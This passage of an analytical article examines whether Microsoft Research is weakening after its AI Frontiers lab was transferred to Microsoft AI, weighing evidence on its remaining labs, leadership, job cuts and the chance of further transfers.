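| Research on models and agents | MSR strengthens other groups or starts a new one | MSR leaves most of it to MAI |
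| Job cuts | MSR loses no larger a share of its staff than the rest of Microsoft | MSR loses a larger share |
| Papers | The remaining labs publish about as much in 2027 as before | Their output falls once work begun before the move has appeared |

Tsyganskiy's own statements fall in the first row. GeekWire reported that when he took over, he pointed to MSR's advances in AI, computer systems and scientific discovery that had led to both products and academic papers. Almost any new head of a research organisation would say the same. It is slightly more informative that he also kept his job as chief information security officer, which leaves him less time for MSR than a full-time head would have. But a senior executive with two jobs may have more influence in the company than a professor with one.

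The news about the other labs is better. Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026), published on 28 September, two weeks after the notice about AI Frontiers, describes how the new lab built up its work with government, universities and industry. The piece is promotional, and Microsoft opened the lab when Lee was still in charge, so it shows that Tsyganskiy has kept an earlier investment rather than made a new one. However, an organisation in serious trouble might well have closed such a young lab.

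Microsoft's profile of Lili Cheng lists her as head of four MSR labs in the Americas, in Redmond, New England, New York and Montreal. The New York lab, which Langford helped to found in 2012, is therefore separate from the New York group he led in AI Frontiers, and the transfer did not in itself close the lab. The profile describes the north-eastern labs as focused on machine learning and on AI's effects on the economy and society.

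Cheng's previous job was chief technology officer of a group that makes business applications, where she oversaw Copilot Studio. Microsoft may now prefer to have people from its products and operations run its research, but two appointments, Cheng's and Tsyganskiy's, are too few to establish this. Cheng was also not new to MSR, where her work on conversational software began in 2015. The profile is undated and may describe arrangements from before the move.

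MSR had not handed over all its research on agents. AI Engineer's August profile describes Orchard, an MSR framework for training and evaluating agents on different tasks with shared infrastructure. Orchard was not among the projects that Microsoft Research credited to AI Frontiers in July or September, so it probably belongs to another group and stayed at MSR. If so, MSR still has some of the shared tools that Langford thought it needed. Microsoft Research's *Agentic AI Research and Innovation* also describes a programme of agent research with universities, which followed one that gave academics access to large models. Both efforts seem to predate the move, so whether MSR expands them or lets them shrink will be more telling than their existence.

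There is also no sign that Microsoft has singled out MSR for job cuts. In July, it announced that it would eliminate about 4,800 jobs. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done* (Endicott, 2026) reported that this was about 2.1% of the workforce and that the great majority of the cuts were in Xbox and gaming. *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'* (Betz, 2026) reported that Microsoft denied AI was replacing the people affected. MSR's share of the cuts does not seem to be public, but at the company-wide rate, a lab the size of AI Frontiers would have lost about one person.

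Publication counts will not be much use before 2027 because research takes time to publish. The comparison also has to exclude AI Frontiers, since the lab's move to MAI should by itself lower MSR's total somewhat.

The evidence about the other labs is mildly reassuring, but nearly all of it comes from Microsoft and much of it predates the transfer. Figures for MSR's staff, budget and computing power since March would be far more useful, but Microsoft doesn't seem to have published any.

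### Could Microsoft move other groups?

Langford fears that it will, and that MSR's leaders will not prevent it. Part of his worry is that a product division has a reason to take over a group that does good work on something the division also wants to do. Researchers would then be more secure working on subjects that no product team cared about, which is the opposite of what Tsyganskiy says he wants.

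Langford believes in larger, organised research efforts, but a lab with its own director and staff list is much easier to transfer than 50 researchers who each work on something different. AI Frontiers may have been exposed to a takeover partly because its founders had organised it so well.

So far he has one example. Microsoft Science, which Lee began to lead in March, may be an earlier one, since it covers scientific subjects that MSR had also worked on. If Microsoft formed it from MSR groups, the loss of AI Frontiers would look more like part of a pattern. But GeekWire reported only that Lee had changed jobs, and it is unclear whether any MSR groups went with him. Bubeck had also gone from MSR to a product group before he left for OpenAI, so Microsoft was moving AI researchers closer to its products well before Tsyganskiy took over. It is not clear whether Bubeck wanted to move.

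Microsoft does not seem to have transferred another MSR lab since September. That is only slightly reassuring, because reorganisations are rare. Even if Microsoft moved one MSR lab a year on average, at random times, more than three-quarters of three-month periods would pass without a move. A second transfer within the next year, against the researchers' wishes, would support Langford's view much more strongly than a year without any transfers would weaken it.

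Lee had described a related difficulty in December 2025, when he still ran MSR. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption*, that a research lab harms its own company's business by disrupting it, but gets blamed if a competitor disrupts that business first. The head of MSR therefore sometimes has to protect work that the product divisions don't want. AI Frontiers needed protection from a division that was about to absorb it. That may be harder to provide, because the head of MSR would have to refuse a colleague who can claim to be putting research to use.

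Microsoft could address the fear without promising never to move a lab. It could consult researchers before a transfer, or give them a right to return to MSR within a year if the new arrangement failed. Langford doesn't mention MSR refusing him when he considered going back, so some of his colleagues in MAI might still be able to return.
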